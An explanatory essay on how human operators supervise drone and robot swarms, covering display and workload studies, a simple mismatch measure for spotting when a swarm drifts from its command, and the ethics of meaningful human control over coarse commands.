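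In a further experiment, 21 people steered a flock past obstacles to a goal. They were about equally fast with every display except the one that showed only robots on the edge, which slowed them down. With the ellipses, they judged the flock's position as accurately as when they saw every robot, but they judged its heading less accurately. The best summary therefore depends on what the operator needs to know. Asking operators which display they prefer may not identify the best one, since people ranked the display of robots spread through the group last, even though the display of robots on the edge gave the worst results.

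None of these experiments tested whether people could spot a swarm departing from its orders. They tested skills an operator would need to do that, and people seem weak at the second.

### One commander and about a hundred robots

Adams and colleagues measured the workload of two commanders who took turns directing a mixed group of ground and air vehicles at a US Army training site in November 2021. The data cover twelve shifts. In one shift, the commander started with 91 real vehicles, added 30 simulated ones and sent out 103 different vehicles in all.

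Sensors recorded each commander's heart rate, breathing, posture and speech, as well as the noise in the room. Every five seconds, software estimated workload from these readings on a scale of 0 to 100 and counted 60 or more as overload. The commanders also rated their own workload about every ten minutes.

Of 12,181 usable estimates, 377 (3.1%) were in the overload range, or about 31 minutes out of 17 hours. (The paper's figure of 3.2% is the ratio of overload estimates to normal ones.) Overload occurred in eight of the twelve shifts. The longest spell lasted 4 minutes and 15 seconds, while the commander was trying to issue orders even though the radio network and other parts of the system kept failing. Another lasted 3 minutes and 35 seconds, while the commander was trying to establish how many vehicles were still active, how many were out of action and how many needed new batteries.

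The commanders mostly gave coarse commands. They started a prewritten mission plan, or one phase of it, which sent many vehicles to survey different buildings. They then added orders, such as to survey another building, go to a point, stop or return to the launch area. If a vehicle stayed blocked, the commander could nudge it to move a set distance and plan a new route. For most orders, the commander could choose the vehicles or let a central program assign them.

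The strain came from choosing vehicles individually. One commander felt "red lined" when the automatic choice was untrustworthy and every order needed hand-picked vehicles. The program had been mixing real drones with simulated ones, and launching a real one by mistake could have endangered the safety crew. The commander's experience supports the argument for coarse commands, but they reduce the operator's workload only as long as the operator can trust whatever fills in the details.

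The 3.1% figure is uncertain. Both commanders had helped develop the system, and because of rain, four of the twelve shifts took place in a hotel conference room with only simulated vehicles. The headset left no room for an eye tracker, so the study didn't measure visual workload, although the job is largely visual. It used a fixed average from a model of a person supervising a single aircraft, so the estimate couldn't rise when the screen got busy. But stress seems to have made the estimates of physical effort too high. The commanders' own ratings averaged 33, compared with about 47 for the software.

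The commander also had help from people who watched for safety hazards, changed batteries and ran the program that passed orders to the vehicles. Taranta and colleagues, who built another OFFSET system, divided the work into five roles, including a commander who planned the mission, an operator who commanded the vehicles, and a "swarm health engineer". One person can therefore direct a hundred robots, but so far has done so with several others there to notice and fix problems.

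A swarm's size also changes as robots fail, recharge or return. In the April 2026 study by Hunt and colleagues, which used clips of a vanishing drone, people generally reported the same workload or less when the group had just grown by two or four drones. Shrinking by two tended to have the opposite effect, as if some of the earlier effort had carried over. Both patterns faded after changes of eight or more drones, but people identified the vanished drone more often when the group had shrunk.

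Hunt and colleagues suggest adding robots gradually, which fits their results. They also suggest using large changes to clear the leftover workload. That seems wise only for reductions, since large increases lowered accuracy. The effects of small changes were modest, and the clips lasted seven seconds, so the study provides little evidence about how an operator would perform three hours into a flood response.

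### Comparing the command with the behaviour

Software can take over part of the watching by comparing what the operator requested with what the robots have done. The system in *Scale-Invariant Specifications for Human-Swarm Systems* shows the operator plots of the rovers' progress towards the drawn distribution, along with their positions on a map. The measure E from ergodic control can serve the same purpose, but few operators could interpret its value. A simpler measure is

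mismatch = ½ · Σ |requested share − achieved share|

with the sum taken over the regions. It gives the fraction of the robots' time that went to the wrong region.

Suppose the operator requests 50%, 33% and 17% of the drones' time for regions A, B and C. After 20 minutes, the drones have spent 120, 60 and 20 drone-minutes in those regions, or 60%, 30% and 10%. The mismatch is 10%, so 20 of the 200 drone-minutes were spent in the wrong region. The mismatch doesn't depend on where the drones went within a region, so it would still be 10% if they spent all of A's time over one street.

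The period over which the software measures the mismatch also matters. Suppose the drones follow the request perfectly for an hour, and then a fault sends all ten to A. If the software counts everything since the start, the mismatch takes 15 minutes to reach 10%. If it counts only the last ten minutes, the mismatch reaches 10% in two minutes. But a short period also produces false alarms. If the drones search A together for 30 minutes, then B for 20 and C for 10, they match the request exactly over the hour, but their mismatch after the first ten minutes is 50%.

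The software could help the operator tell slow progress from trouble by simulating the same command and showing the expected mismatch beside the actual one. If the simulation predicts a mismatch of 20% after five minutes and 8% after ten, a group at 21% and then 9% is probably still carrying out the order. A group that stays at 20% has run into something the simulation left out, such as a blocked route, a fault or a survivor. The operator would still have to find out which, but would know that waiting is unlikely to help.

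No measure of this kind can detect a wrong map. Suppose the coordinator wants weights of 3, 2 and 1 for A, B and C, but the operator enters them in reverse. One group of drones follows the map exactly. Another group has a fault and divides its time equally.

| Group | Mismatch with the map as entered | Mismatch with what the coordinator wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the map exactly | 0% | 33% |
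| Divides its time equally | 17% | 17% |

The group that serves the coordinator worse would have a perfect score on the operator's screen. Repairing the faulty group would leave it twice as far from what the coordinator wanted.

Catching this mistake requires evidence that doesn't come from the map, such as where the drones find people. If they find two people in 300 drone-minutes over C and six in 100 drone-minutes over A, they are finding people nine times as fast in A, the region marked as least important. The software could alert the operator to this difference and prompt them to check the weights. Eight people are a small sample, though, and the weights may stand for something else, such as how soon the water will reach each region.

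### Does a coarse command leave a person in control?

Ethicists and lawyers discuss an operator's position as a question of meaningful human control. In 2018 the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for it. The first, which they call tracking, is that a system must respond to people's moral reasons and to the relevant facts around it. The second is that it must be possible to trace what the system does to at least one person involved in its design or use who understands the system and their own responsibility for it. Steane and colleagues also cite a 2015 account that places more responsibility on the operator, who must make informed decisions, know enough about their consequences and have proper training.

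Neither of the 2018 conditions requires detailed commands. In *Crisis Governance at the Joints*, a November review of human-swarm teams in crisis management, Longo (2026) concludes that drones can navigate, map and search by themselves as long as people and institutions control the mission's purpose and limits, the classifications that matter morally, and the review afterwards. This is persuasive because the coordinator's reasons are about people and districts, not the paths of individual drones. A commander who has to choose every vehicle also has less attention left for those reasons.

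The argument against coarse commands is that they often leave out the reason. The coordinator gives A a weight of 3 because people are stranded there, but the drones keep applying that weight after boats have taken everyone away. The drones may also miss the facts that matter. Longo cites a test in which drones estimated people's heart rates with an average error of 14.3 beats per minute and got no usable result from a third of the recordings. A command to help the most urgent cases first would then partly favour the people who are easiest to measure.

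Designers can narrow this gap by attaching the reason to the command, such as "A counts 3 until the boats report it clear". A coarse command can probably meet the tracking condition if the robots can check its reason, or if someone can tell them when the reason no longer holds. A weight given without a reason meets the condition only while the operator keeps watching.

Tracing is harder to satisfy because perhaps nobody understands everything that happened. The designer knows that coverage control divides robots in proportion to the square root of the weights but has never seen the town. The operator knows the town but may think that a weight of 3 brings three times as many drones. Longo proposes dividing responsibility explicitly among engineers, operators, commanders and organisations, according to what each can know and change. Otherwise the operator may become what the researcher Madeleine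 Elish calls a moral crumple zone, the person nearest the machine who takes the blame for failures that began elsewhere.

That division is sensible, but Longo offers it as a working hypothesis, and the review contains no test of it. It also doesn't guarantee that anyone will combine the separate pieces of understanding. Before a mission, a designer could show the operator how many drones will go to each region under each weight, and the operator could confirm that this is what they want. At least one person would then understand both the order and its likely effect.

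Tracing also depends on records. Longo recommends logging the reasons available at the time as well as the outcome. In the last shift that Adams and colleagues studied, two commanders directed the vehicles together from the same room. The system's designers hadn't planned for two commanders, and its log didn't record which one had given each order.
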